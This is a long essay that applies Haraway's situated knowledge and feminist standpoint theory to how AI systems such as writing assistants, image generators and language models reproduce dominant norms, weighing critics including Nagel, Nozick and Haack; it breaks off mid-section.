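# Situated Knowledge and Critical Computing: Feminist Critiques of How AI Systems Reinforce Dominant Norms

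## The claim, and the terms needed to follow it

Feminist critics of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that systems which companies present as neutral often carry the standards of the groups whose records, categories and judgements went into them. The argument draws on two bodies of work. The first starts from Donna Haraway's 1988 argument that people always make knowledge from a particular position, and that this knowledge is objective only if others can locate that position and hold it to account. Haraway, an American scholar of science, called this situated knowledge. The second is critical computing, a tradition in which researchers and designers question the assumptions and power relations in computing and build systems to try out alternatives. Critics have applied the argument to face recognition, hiring software and medical tools, and increasingly to language models, which produce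 the text in chatbots and writing assistants by predicting what is likely to come next.

In an invented example, a woman is writing to an old friend in an email program with an AI writing assistant. She types "On Sunday the whole family was home for dinner, and", and the assistant suggests "Mum made her famous roast while Dad set the table." If she grew up in that sort of household, the suggestion saves her a few seconds. But another user has two fathers, and another's mother died last year. A third grew up in a house where a grandmother did all the cooking, people sat on the floor around shared dishes, and nobody ate roasts. These users can ignore the suggestion and type what they meant, so they haven't lost much. Still, they have to correct a description of their own lives when a user whose family fits the suggestion does not, and the same thing may happen again when they write about a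 wedding.

The makers gathered a great deal of text in which sentences about mothers cooking were common, and they built a tool that offers the most likely continuation. No engineer wrote a rule that mothers cook. The critique is that a system can treat one group's way of living as the standard without anyone intending harm, and that the people who fit the standard are the least likely to notice. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether such suggestions change what people go on to write.

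OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. This is one company's count and excludes people who use only its rivals' products. Few of these users are writing about Sunday dinner at any given moment, but a default that is a slightly poor fit for one in twenty of them would affect sixty million people.

### Dominant norms and unmarked categories

A dominant norm is a more powerful group's standard of what is normal or correct that people or institutions apply to everyone. An unmarked category is the group that speakers treat as the default person, so they name only the exceptions. The term comes from linguistics, where the marked form is the one with the extra word, such as "women's football" as opposed to "football", or "male nurse" as opposed to "nurse". The unmarked group depends on the setting and is not always the powerful one, since women are the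 default in nursing. Someone can say "male nurse" and still believe that men make good nurses.

Image generators make the idea easy to see, because a realistic picture of a person has to show some skin colour even when the request mentions none. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI, for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times for each phrase. The analysis classed the people in more than 96 per cent of each generator's pictures as white. Google's system showed women more often, while OpenAI's showed men more often. Whiteness was therefore the unmarked category in both products but maleness in only one, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the critique in which the default is always a white man. Balestrio makes no claim about what the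 developers intended.

Text doesn't show what a person looks like, so researchers have to look for the default person indirectly. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compares language models' responses to social scenarios with and without a demographic description of the people involved. The responses without a description were closest to those for people who were middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, politically centrist and atheist, among other traits. On disability, the able-bodied description came closest in all five models. "Atheist" is surprising here, since atheists are a minority in most countries and seldom a powerful one. A likely explanation is that a response has no reason to mention religion when the person is an atheist or isn't described at all. If so, the method detects traits that don't need mentioning, which is roughly what an unmarked category is. Showing that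 such a category is also a dominant norm takes further evidence about power.

### A pattern, a norm and an unjust norm

People who argue about the family dinner often conflate claims that need different evidence. One is that most families, or most families in the text the engineers gathered, eat roughly as the suggestion describes. Counting can establish whether the roast is a common pattern in this sense.

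Someone might instead say that the pattern works as a norm, meaning that the product treats it as the definition of a family dinner and leaves people whose dinners differ to explain themselves or correct the product. The evidence for this is a difference in treatment, such as some users getting suggestions that fit while others keep deleting ones that don't.

Calling the norm unjust is a further claim. It means that the norm burdens people who had no say in it, for no reason they could be expected to accept. Counting cannot establish this without a moral argument, and many norms are not unjust. A spelling checker that flags "recieve" enforces a norm that benefits nearly everyone who writes English. A spelling checker that accepts "Taylor" but flags "Okonkwo" also enforces a norm, but it is much harder to say whom that norm helps.

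Both sides skip steps. Critics sometimes show that a system's output is skewed and conclude, without further argument, that it is unjust. Defenders often reply that the model only reflects the statistics. This answers the charge that somebody made the pattern up, but not the question of whether a product should make the pattern everyone's default. The reply can also be factually wrong. White people are nowhere near 96 per cent of humanity, so the generators that Balestrio tested were not reproducing the statistics of the world. At most they were reproducing the statistics of a collection of pictures that somebody chose.

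### From a body of text to a product

A language model first learns from a corpus, a body of text that includes web pages, books and computer code. Engineers filter this text before using it. They remove duplicates and spam, and usually also pages that an automatic test rates as poor or offensive. Each such test depends on somebody's view of what good text looks like.

In the first training, called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment, or token). A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus, so pre-training pushes the model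 towards that match. Suppose, with made-up figures, that out of every 100 sentences that begin like the one in the email, 60 go on to a mother cooking, 15 to a father, 10 to a grandmother and 15 to something else. A model that had learned this perfectly would give the mother a probability of 0.6.

At this point the company has a base model, which continues text and does little else. Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how the model responds. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, following guidelines the company wrote. The training then makes answers like the ones they preferred more likely. For example, if the raters prefer answers that mention the roast because they find it heart-warming, the model becomes more likely to mention it.

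Some evidence suggests that defaults change at this stage. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares the labels that language models and human annotators from different groups assign to text. All the models matched white and college-educated annotators best, and matched men and women about equally well. The gap between how well they matched white and Black annotators averaged 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. On age, base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most of the fine-tuned models to the youngest. The gaps shrink when the comparison accounts for the different numbers of annotators in each group, so their exact sizes deserve little weight, and the shift on age is stronger evidence. Fine-tuning seems to have changed whose judgements the models match most closely, without making them match every group equally well.

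The company then adds a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. For an email assistant, the company might ask for suggestions that are short, cheerful and suitable for work. The request for cheerfulness already makes the suggestions less likely to mention the dead mother.

The interface, the part of a system that the user sees, can change how often each suggestion appears. A model that gives the grandmother a probability of 0.1 could offer her one time in ten. An assistant that uses the same model but displays only the most likely continuation will offer the mother every time, though she accounts for only 60 per cent of the corpus. A designer who displayed three suggestions, or who waited until the user had typed who was cooking, would get a different result from the same probabilities. Such choices are part of human-computer interaction,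 the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems with that use in mind. Much of critical computing developed within this field.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe a model's outlook as "laminar", meaning that it builds up in layers from the corpus, tuning, system prompt, application and live conversation. The conversation is included because what a user has already said can affect the response. For example, a user who has mentioned her grandmother may well get a better suggestion. A complaint about "the model" may therefore concern a decision made at another layer, which a different team could quickly reverse.

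### Bias, and who set the standard

Most public discussion of all this uses the word bias. In its plainest technical sense, bias is deviation from a standard. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased relative to the user's true weight, and nobody thinks worse of the scale. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the word a moral sense in computing in 1996, when they used it for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". They distinguished three kinds by origin:

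- Pre-existing bias comes from society and is there before the system is. If people have mostly written about mothers cooking, the corpus will have it.
- Technical bias comes from the way engineers construct the system. A suggestion box with room for one continuation is an example.
- Emergent bias appears in use. A company might tune its assistant with British customers and then sell it in Jakarta, where a Sunday roast means little.

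*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies the concepts of technical and emergent bias to machine learning, with attention to systems that operators update using clicks and likes. A writing assistant updated this way would become more likely to suggest a roast each time a user accepted one. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes a longer feedback loop, in which one model's biased output becomes part of the next model's training data.

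All of this presupposes a standard, and sometimes there is an obvious one. The Gender Equity Policy Institute reports that a large American online lender's pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayment record justified. The standard here is repayment, and an auditor can measure the gap between it and the rating. The family dinner example has no such standard. An unbiased system might follow the frequencies in the corpus or those in the user's own country, give every kind of household an equal turn, fit its suggestion to this particular user's family, or make no suggestion at all. These aims conflict, so whoever chooses among them sets the standard.

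This is why the critique asks who made the choice. Murray-Rust and colleagues write that most talk of bias contains a silent "relative to", and they cite Ghosh and Wilson's survey of 189 papers on AI bias, 82 per cent of which gave no working definition of the term. They also discuss websites that require users to register under their real names. An audit could establish whose names the software wrongly rejects most often, but it would not address what a real name is, who decides, or whether the site needs the rule.

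Murray-Rust and colleagues conclude that "bias" is the wrong word for what language models do in general use. They prefer "positionality", the social and institutional position from which someone, or by extension a system, describes the world. They accept that "bias" works well for decisions such as lending, where a law or benchmark sets an external standard. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because people also ask language models questions that have right answers. The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes a test in which a patient was short of breath because of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, ranked panic or anxiety higher among the likely diagnoses when the patient was a woman. "Biased" is the right word for this result because the correct diagnosis provides a standard.

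### Feminism as an analysis of power

The same institute lists a male baseline for a patient among the defaults in AI systems "that no one examined". Under that baseline, women's symptoms are considered atypical when they differ from men's. Feminist writers have long dealt with such arrangements. Feminism here means an analysis of power as well as of women's situation. Its questions are who does the work, who gets to describe it, and whose description is treated as the general one. The dinner suggestion raises all three. Women do most of the unpaid cooking in many homes, and the grey text presents that division of labour as a pleasant part of Sundays. The same questions apply to disability, class or language, even when no woman is involved.

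They also apply among women, who do not all share one situation. Intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989, is the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine, so adding up their separate effects does not describe the position of someone who faces both. In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that Balestrio summarises, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing gender from a photograph were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30 per cent of the time.

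## Haraway's argument for situated knowledge

Haraway (1988) wrote *Situated Knowledges* for feminists who disagreed about whether to keep the word "objectivity". The essay began as a commentary on the philosopher Sandra Harding's *The Science Question in Feminism*. Haraway presented the commentary at an American Philosophical Association meeting in San Francisco in March 1987. She had trained as a biologist and was finishing a history of primatology. Her prose is dense and full of jokes, so readers have to separate out the claims in her argument before they can test it.

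### The dilemma she starts from

Haraway describes feminists as trying to climb a greased pole while holding on to both ends. At one end is strong social constructionism, the view that scientific facts are products of persuasion and power. On this view, people who draw a line between those who know and those who don't are competing for power, whatever they say about truth. Haraway understands the appeal, because some biologists had presented women's subordination as natural, and it was useful to show that every part of such an account had a history and could have turned out differently.

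But constructionism applies to feminist claims too. If the claim that women are naturally passive is only a power move, then so is the reply that they aren't, and a feminist can't meaningfully call the biology wrong. Haraway joked that constructionism had given feminists one more excuse for not learning modern physics, and a reason to stop repairing their own cars.

At the other end are feminists who insist that some accounts of the world are better than others. They can still say that a theory is wrong, but they risk also adopting the doctrine of objectivity found in elementary textbooks, in which a scientist who follows the method adds nothing of their own and who they are makes no difference. Haraway objects that under this doctrine people lose track of how they arrived at a result "just where someone might be held responsible for something".

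Haraway wanted to keep what was right in both positions. She held that all knowledge has a history that could have gone differently, that people can examine their own ways of making meaning, and that some accounts of a real world are still more faithful than others. She called this combination "both contradictory and necessary". On a charitable reading, it looks contradictory only to someone who misunderstands how seeing works, which she discusses next.

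### Seeing with eyes and machines

Many feminists distrusted vision as a metaphor for knowledge because it suggests someone who watches others from a distance and stays out of sight. Haraway kept the metaphor, arguing that real eyes and cameras don't work like that.

One of her examples is a book about the National Geographic Society's first hundred years, which included colour pictures of the outer planets that invited readers to feel present at the moment of discovery. A space probe records differences in the radiation that reaches its instruments and sends them to Earth as digital signals. Computers reassemble the signals into an image, and someone enhances the colours. Haraway objects that the book presented the pictures as plain recordings of what is there, while also celebrating them as heroic feats of engineering, though she doesn't say they are fakes. A reader who took such a picture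 for the view from a spacecraft window would be wrong about the colours, and couldn't tell from the page which of them came from the planet. The next chapter presented immune cells and viruses in the same way, with full-colour pictures made using lasers and electron microscopes.

Haraway called the illusion of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She listed technologies that encourage it, including medical scanners, surveillance satellites, office display screens and "artificial intelligence-linked graphic manipulation systems". In 1988 this last phrase meant image processing, and critics did not apply the god trick to language models until decades later. But she already counted software that alters pictures as part of the apparatus of vision.

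Haraway argues that every visual system, including the human eye, actively processes what reaches it and picks up differences that others miss. She says she learned this partly while walking her dogs. A dog has no fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives people sharp central vision, and it has few cells for colour, but a large part of its brain deals with smell. Her other examples are the compound eyes of insects and the camera of a spy satellite.

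Haraway argues that people can learn how others see and what they leave out, "even when the other is our own machine", so no one is locked inside their own way of seeing. She counts this learning as part of objectivity. An engineer who calibrates satellite cameras would probably agree with her, at least on this point.

### The argument in steps

Haraway doesn't set her argument out as premises. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

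1. All seeing passes through a body, an instrument or both.
2. Every body and every instrument selects, because it registers some differences and misses others.
3. People can hold a claim to account only if they can locate the selection behind it, meaning that they can find out who or what did the looking, from where and by what means.
4. The view from nowhere hides that location, and so does relativism.
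5. Objectivity therefore consists of partial views that people can locate, question and join together.

The first two premises are hard to deny for eyes and cameras. Haraway applies them to knowledge in general, where they are less obvious, since someone who adds two and two doesn't seem to be looking from anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that feminist philosophers don't claim that "2+2=4" or "water quenches thirst" depends on gender. Selection is easier to see in the questions people ask and the stories they tell with the answers. In an example the entry takes from Haraway's work on primatology, some scientists told the story of how apes became human as a heroic drama in which hunting, presumably by men, caused the change. The data equally supported an account built around gathering and child care, so a scientist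 who told the hunting story could have been right about every bone and stone tool and still have chosen which story to tell.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which concerns responsibility more than optics. Suppose a town council publishes a map of unsafe streets. Residents who think the map is wrong need to know whether it came from police records, a telephone survey or a councillor's impressions. If it came from police records, a street where people don't call the police will look safe. Residents who can't find out the source can believe or disbelieve the map, but they can't do much to correct it. Haraway calls a claim irresponsible when nobody can call it to account in this way.

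The fourth premise also applies to relativism, which here means the view that every perspective is as good as every other. Haraway calls it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Someone who says that the council's map and the residents' map are equally valid has stopped asking how each group made its map, and is talking as though they stood above both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haraway rejects both relativism and the older doctrine of objectivity because they let people escape responsibility for the descriptions they produce. Writers who cite her for the idea that everyone has their own truth are therefore attributing to her a view she rejects.

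Locating a view doesn't make it accurate. A councillor who admits that the map shows only his own impressions is fully accountable, but he may still be wrong about every street. Correcting him requires joining his view to others, by comparing his impressions with police records and residents' accounts. So it matters a good deal what Haraway means by joining.

### How partial views join

Haraway uses the term "partial connection" for how people can join their view to someone else's without pretending to be that person. They can do this because no one's view is complete. Her dogs suggest an illustration, in which a handler and a dog search for a lost walker. The dog cannot read a map, and the handler cannot smell the trail but has learned what a change in the dog's pace means. Together they may find someone whom neither would have found alone.

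Haraway is as hostile to "holisms built out of summing and subsuming parts" as she is to relativism. One reason is that nobody can occupy every position, so a person who claims to have added them all up is again claiming to see from everywhere. Another is that adding views together requires a common measure. Haraway accepts translation between different ways of knowing, and says that science has always been a search for it. She calls it reductionism only when everyone has to use one language as the standard for every translation, and she compares the effect with that of money. Suppose a council asks residents to score each street out of ten for safety and averages the scores with the crime rate. The result includes the residents' scores but not their reasons for avoiding the underpass when the school closes.

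Haraway prefers views "from below", from people with less power, but with more conditions than her readers usually mention. She thinks such people have a decent chance of noticing when someone powerful claims to see everything. But she says their positions are not "innocent" and need the same critical examination as any other. Seeing from them takes as much skill as using the most advanced scientific instruments. She also warns academics against romanticising the views of the less powerful, or claiming to speak from positions they don't hold. Scholars separately dispute how far anyone should rank perspectives and what Harding's demand for strong objectivity adds.

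Belonging to a group doesn't supply the knowledge either. "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science", Haraway writes, and she lists being a woman alongside being a cell or a molecule. People don't see themselves directly, and they need concepts and methods to understand their own lives. There is some evidence for this in research by Clayton and Crosby, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which many women who knew that women in general were at a disadvantage had difficulty recognising their own.

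People have tended to neglect this part of the essay as its title has become famous. In their introduction to Haraway's *Savoirs situés* (2026), a new French edition, Baptiste Lanaspeze and Marin Schaffner complain that people increasingly invoke situated knowledge when they list their gender, race and class, as if these traits were knowledge in themselves. By Haraway's own standard, such a list is at most a beginning, because it identifies a person's social position but not what they did to learn anything from it.

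### The thing studied as an active party

In the last part of the essay, which is harder to accept, Haraway argues that researchers should picture what they study as an actor, not as passive material. For the study of people this is close to common sense, because people respond to being studied and have their own understanding of what they are doing. Feminist philosophers have described what happens when researchers forget this. In a case outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, men use their power over women to get submissive behaviour, assume that they are only observing it, and attribute it to women's nature. Because the men fail to locate themselves in the explanation, they make a false claim about the cause of behaviour they helped to produce, and this is worse than giving an incomplete picture. The case is some of the best support for Haraway's third premise.

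Haraway extends the point to animals and then to the world in general. Her animal example is the work of primatologists, many of them women, who reconsidered what counted as female sex and whose accounts left the female with almost no passive properties. She doesn't say that these accounts are simply true, and she expects people to keep contesting them. For the world as a whole, she uses Coyote, the trickster of Native American stories from the Southwest, to describe investigators who keep trying to get things right while knowing they will sometimes be fooled.

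This claim is hard to defend literally for planets, which can't plan or trick anyone. A more modest reading is that the world can surprise investigators regardless of what they have agreed among themselves, and a strong constructionist has trouble explaining how.

Haraway asks for faithful accounts of a real world, but later in the essay she says that her approach is not a version of realism and that objects do not exist "as such" before people draw boundaries around them. She does not explain how these claims fit together. They may be compatible if people decide where one species or disease ends and the next begins, but not what happens within those boundaries. This reading works better for diseases than for Jupiter, which orbited the sun long before anyone distinguished it from other objects.

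### The objection that origins don't settle truth

A prejudiced person can hold a true belief. The American sociologist Robert Merton made this idea a rule of scientific conduct in 1942, writing that a claimant's "race, nationality, religion, class, and personal qualities are as such irrelevant" (quoted in Reutlinger, 2021, *Objectivity as Independence*). At the time, some German physicists were dismissing relativity as Jewish physics, which the rule would forbid. Attention to who is speaking has often harmed the people whom Haraway wants others to hear.

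The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a subtler form of the objection, which the German sociologist Max Weber made in 1904. Weber agreed that all knowledge of cultural life comes from particular points of view, because social reality is too complex to describe in full and researchers' values decide what is worth studying. But he held that once researchers have chosen a question, the answer is valid for everyone who seeks the truth. Weber accepted something close to Haraway's first two premises, at least for the study of society, but he thought only the questions depended on the researcher's point of view.

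The best reply on Haraway's behalf is that location affects how much trust a piece of evidence deserves, even if it doesn't settle what is true. Reutlinger gives an example that supports this reply, although his own theory is closer to Merton's. A scientist learns that a colleague has failed to repeat her experiment, which counts against her result. She then learns that the colleague left out relevant data and is funded by a company with a stake in the result. The failure no longer gives her a good reason to doubt her result. The funding doesn't prove her right, which Reutlinger says depends on whether others can repeat the experiment later, but information about where the colleague's claim came from has changed what it is reasonable to believe.

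Weber's line between questions and answers is also less firm than it looks. Scientists who asked what drove human evolution had already chosen their question. If the data fitted the hunting and gathering stories equally well, something other than the data led them to prefer one, and Weber's assurance doesn't apply to that choice.

The objection still shows that the third premise is too strong. If a forecaster says that it will rain on Tuesday, people can hold the forecaster to account on Tuesday without knowing anything about the instruments or who paid for them. People need to locate the selection behind a claim only when they cannot check the claim independently, or when everyone who has checked it shares the same position. These conditions apply to many beliefs about other people, but to fewer beliefs about the weather.

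It is also unclear which of the many facts about a researcher's position matter to the research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it isn't "grossly exaggerated" to treat class, race and gender as important in the construction of physical theories. Haraway says her point applies to elementary particles as well as to genes and social classes. However, her most detailed case comes from the study of primates, and she offers none in which a physicist's gender changed a result about particles. Without a rule for telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones, critics have to show which facts matter in each subject separately.

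### Objectivity as what stays the same

Other philosophers count as objective whatever stays the same when the viewpoint changes, and deny that objectivity has much to do with location. In one influential account, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) describes how people arrive at a physical picture of the world by stepping back from their own view. They first recognise that things cause perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then notice that the properties that cause these perceptions also affect other objects and exist when nobody perceives them, so the properties need not resemble the way they appear. Finally, they try to describe those properties without mentioning how anything looks, feels or smells. A room may feel warm to one person and cold to another, but it has one temperature. A creature with different senses could share this physics if it could reason and do mathematics.

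This sounds like the god trick. Nagel later called a book *The View from Nowhere*, and Haraway attacks a "gaze from nowhere", though she doesn't cite him. But the resemblance is partly verbal. For Nagel, stepping back means forming a new view that includes the old one and its relation to the world, so the observer becomes part of what needs explaining. Haraway wants much the same from someone who looks at a colour-enhanced image of a planet. Nagel also insists that the method has limits. A purely physical description leaves out points of view, which are real, so he concludes that "not all reality is objective".

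The fourth premise is therefore a fair criticism of people who claim authority while hiding how they formed their view, but not of Nagel, whose method requires people to examine how they formed theirs. Nagel and Haraway still disagree about what stepping back achieves. Nagel thinks each successful step back gives people a view that depends less on where they stand and can correct the previous one. Haraway thinks the new view has a position too, and that it always makes sense to ask who stepped back and with what instruments.

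Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, made the idea more exact in his 2001 book *Invariances*. In the definition that Reutlinger quotes, an objective fact is one that is "invariant under all admissible transformations". A transformation is a systematic change of viewpoint or description, such as the switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which changes the numbers but not the temperature.

Nozick's main example comes from Einstein's special theory of relativity, and Colin McGinn quotes it at length in a review for The New York Review of Books. Observers moving at different steady speeds disagree about how much time passed between two events and about how far apart the events were. They agree about a combination of the two, called the interval:

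interval = √(*t*² − *x*²)

Here *t* is the time between the events in seconds and *x* is the distance between them in light-seconds (the distance light travels in a second). Suppose one observer measures 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds. The interval is √(25 − 9) = 4. A second observer, who is present at both events, measures 4 seconds and no distance, so the interval is again 4. A third, who passes the first at the same speed as the second but in the opposite direction, measures 8.5 seconds and 7.5 light-seconds, which gives √(72.25 − 56.25) = 4.

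Each pair of measurements is partial and locatable. On Nozick's account, the objective fact is the 4. If he is right, objectivity lies in what stays the same across positions, and Haraway is wrong to treat partial, located knowledge as the goal when it is only the starting point.

The definition also has problems. McGinn points out that denting a bottle changes its shape but not its position, and this hardly makes the shape less objective. Reutlinger adds that his political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, but nobody would call them objective for that reason. Whether staying the same makes something objective depends on what it is and what has changed around it.

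Haraway's best reply starts from Reutlinger's argument that no result is independent of everything, only of a stated range of alternatives, which he calls a contrast class. If doctors in twenty hospitals test a drug only on men and all find the same safe dose, the result is stable across hospitals, but nobody has shown that it is stable across the sexes. To discover the gap, someone has to ask whose bodies the result came from, which is Haraway's question. Reutlinger's remedy is to widen the range by adding features such as nationality, class, gender and funding. Researchers who know where a result came from can see what they have yet to vary.

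The calculation in the relativity example illustrates a similar point. If someone combines the first observer's 5 seconds with the second observer's zero distance, the formula gives 5, which is wrong for every observer. The formula gives the right answer only if each measurement stays labeled with the observer who made it.

Kukla (2008) offers a way to reconcile the two ideas. Kukla defines objectivity in the broadest sense as "epistemic accountability to the real", and reports standpoint theorists' argument that different standpoints give different access to objective truths. A fact can be the same for everyone and still be easier to discover from some positions than from others. On this account, combining partial views is a way to find out what stays the same across them.

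Haraway would probably not accept this entirely, because she distrusts the idea that all views should end in one account. In the street map example, the number of assaults in a street last year is the same whoever counts them, so if the police and the residents disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. But whether the street is unsafe depends partly on what people fear and what they need to do there, and an old man and a group of teenagers may never agree. Nagel and Nozick describe the aim well for counting assaults. Haraway gives good reasons not to treat one group's answer about safety as everyone's, but she offers no test of when the joined views are right, and no rule for what to do when they can't be joined.

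## How to choose between perspectives when every perspective is partial

Haraway didn't settle what to do when partial views can't be combined. That matters most when two honest people disagree and someone has to act on the answer. Suppose a company is building a filter for abusive messages in workplace chat and pays people to label training examples. One message, from a building firm, reads "Look who finally turned up, princess." A man who spent years on building sites labels it friendly banter. A woman who trained as an electrician and then left the trade labels it abusive. Neither knows who sent it or to whom.

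A feminist critic might say that the man's label shows male bias. He could reply that, by the critic's own account, everyone judges from a particular position, so the woman's label shows bias too. The philosopher Louise Antony named this difficulty the bias paradox in 1993. Feminists had attacked impartiality as an unreachable ideal while also attacking men for not reaching it. In *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), Antony asks, "If we reject objectivity, how can we explain what's wrong with bias?"

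Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets the difficulty out in premises. One version runs roughly as follows:

1. All knowledge depends on the knower's social position.
2. Some positions give a less distorted view than others.
3. If all knowledge depends on position, nobody can know that one position gives a less distorted view than another.

Someone who accepts all of these claims believes something that, by their own account, they can't know. Most replies deny that people need a neutral position to tell a better view from a worse one. These replies have some merit, since a person with several unreliable clocks can still find out that one is wrong by comparing it with the others and with the sunrise.

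### Noticing, advantage and automatic privilege

The dispute is hard to follow because people use the word "standpoint" for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that a person's position affects what they notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* quotes an example from Terri Elliot, in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Haraway and all the feminist philosophers discussed below accept this claim, and their critics have little reason to deny it.

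A stronger claim is that subordinated groups have an advantage on some questions. Advantages of this kind are ordinary. For example, mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with a car (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Standpoint theorists extend the idea to power. They argue that people under someone else's control have to learn how that person thinks, while the person in control can get by knowing little about them. Under colonisation, Māori had to learn English, but the colonisers did not have to learn Māori. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding all hold that subordinated groups can have such an advantage, as do the later philosophers Alison Wylie, Kristen Intemann and Kristina Rolin. Haraway makes a cautious version of the claim. One reason she prefers views from below is that they are the least likely to let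 anyone deny that all knowledge involves interpretation (quoted in Hester 2024, *Sight Beyond Site*).

Few philosophers, if any, defend the strongest claim, called automatic privilege, that members of subordinated groups are right because of who they are. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, complains of "persistent misunderstandings" that attribute it to standpoint theorists. Some early work came fairly close. In the 1980s, Hartsock drew on a psychoanalytic theory that girls raised by their mothers develop a more practical and caring style of thought than boys do. If that were true, women would know some things better partly because they were women. But even Hartsock thought that women had to achieve a feminist standpoint through political struggle, and most standpoint theorists have since dropped the idea that women think alike.

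### Starting from subordinated lives

Hartsock adapted her theory from Marx, who thought that workers could come to understand capitalism better than capitalists do. She argued that women learn which needs a household or a society fails to meet because they do the work of feeding, cleaning and caring for people, while the men who benefit from that work can ignore those needs. One of her examples is a character in a Marilyn French novel who washes a toilet that three males use and reflects that doing so keeps her in touch with necessity.

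Collins wrote about the "outsider within", a member of an institution whom the other members don't treat as typical. A Black woman professor knows how a university works from the inside, and can also see which of its habits look strange to people it has usually kept out. Collins did not think that experience was enough, because the stereotype of the loyal Black servant limited what people could think about Black women, including what Black women could think about themselves. In her account, Black women had to work together to develop a better description.

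Standpoint theorists distinguish a standpoint from a perspective. Everyone has a perspective, and Harding says people can get one just by "opening one's eyes". A standpoint is a shared understanding that a group reaches through political struggle and reflection. Men can contribute to a feminist standpoint, and Tilton argues that they can also achieve one themselves.

Hartsock and Collins build on situated knowledge by claiming that some positions are better places to start than others. A bank manager who admits that his view of poverty comes from reading loan applications has partly located that view, as Haraway asks, but on Hartsock's account he has probably started in the wrong place.

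Haraway describes what makes knowledge objective, and Harding turned this into a demand on researchers, which she called strong objectivity. Ordinary scientific checks often catch a prejudice that only some researchers hold, but they tend to miss one that all researchers share. Harding therefore wanted researchers to draw their first questions from the lives of marginalised people, before collecting any data, and to include such people in the research. She also wanted researchers to examine how their own position and background beliefs might affect their results, as they would examine the beliefs of the people they study.

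Research on family violence gives some support to Harding's approach. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feminists who asked why violence against wives was so common, and why people blamed the wives, helped prompt researchers to study its causes. The research then widened to include violence against children, elderly people and male partners, so questions that began with women's lives also led to a better understanding of what happens to some men.

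### Criticism within a diverse community

Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, argues instead that people need critics who don't share their background assumptions. An observation supports a theory only in combination with such assumptions. In the sixteenth century, for example, astronomers failed to observe stellar parallax, the slight shift in a star's apparent position that should occur if the Earth moves. Some took this as evidence that the Earth stands still, while others, starting from different assumptions, took it as evidence that the stars are very far away. Longino argues that social values can influence which assumptions scientists choose, and that people rarely notice an assumption when everyone around them shares it.

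Longino holds that a community's work is objective to the degree that the community meets four conditions, which Rolin summarises in *Philosophy of Science*. Members have recognised places to criticise one another, change their views in response to criticism, and share public standards for judging it. They also treat one another as intellectual equals, except where they differ in expertise, so that nobody wins an argument through wealth or rank.

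Situated knowledge concerns the position behind a claim, but for Longino, objectivity depends on how a whole community practices inquiry. A researcher could describe her position in full and still fall short of objectivity if nobody who saw things differently had a real chance to object. Longino also doesn't assume in advance that any group sees more clearly than others. She thinks standpoint theory is circular, because deciding whose position gives the clearest view of society requires an account of how power works there, and that account also comes from someone's position.

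On Longino's view, people can fault a bias if it doesn't survive criticism from those who don't share it, even if none of the critics is neutral. In practice, though, communities often fall far short of her four conditions, and her account offers little help to a woman who works in such a community. Rolin also reports the worry that sexist scientists who had become a minority could demand a hearing for the sake of diversity. Intemann replies that a community need not take values seriously once sustained inquiry has shown them to be unjustified. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, adds that diversity isn't enough, and that institutions also have to counter the injustices that keep some people from being heard.

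Antony resolves the paradox by arguing that bias isn't bad in itself. Young children hear too little evidence to settle a language's grammar, so they could not learn it without built-in tendencies to prefer some guesses over others. She compares bias to a bent coin, which is harmless in a magician's act but unfair in a bet. A bias deserves criticism when it leads people to believe falsehoods or treat others unfairly in the setting where they use it. This test works well when somebody can check the belief, but it helps less with the message from the building site, where the labellers disagree partly about what would count as a mistake.

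### The critics

Susan Haack, a British philosopher who described herself as an "old feminist," objected in the 1990s to the idea of a feminist theory of knowledge. She agreed that much of what had passed for fact about women was false but, like Haraway, denied that this makes facts and evidence mere covers for power. Haack also argued that people who let their politics decide what to accept have stopped inquiring and are arguing for a conclusion they had already reached.

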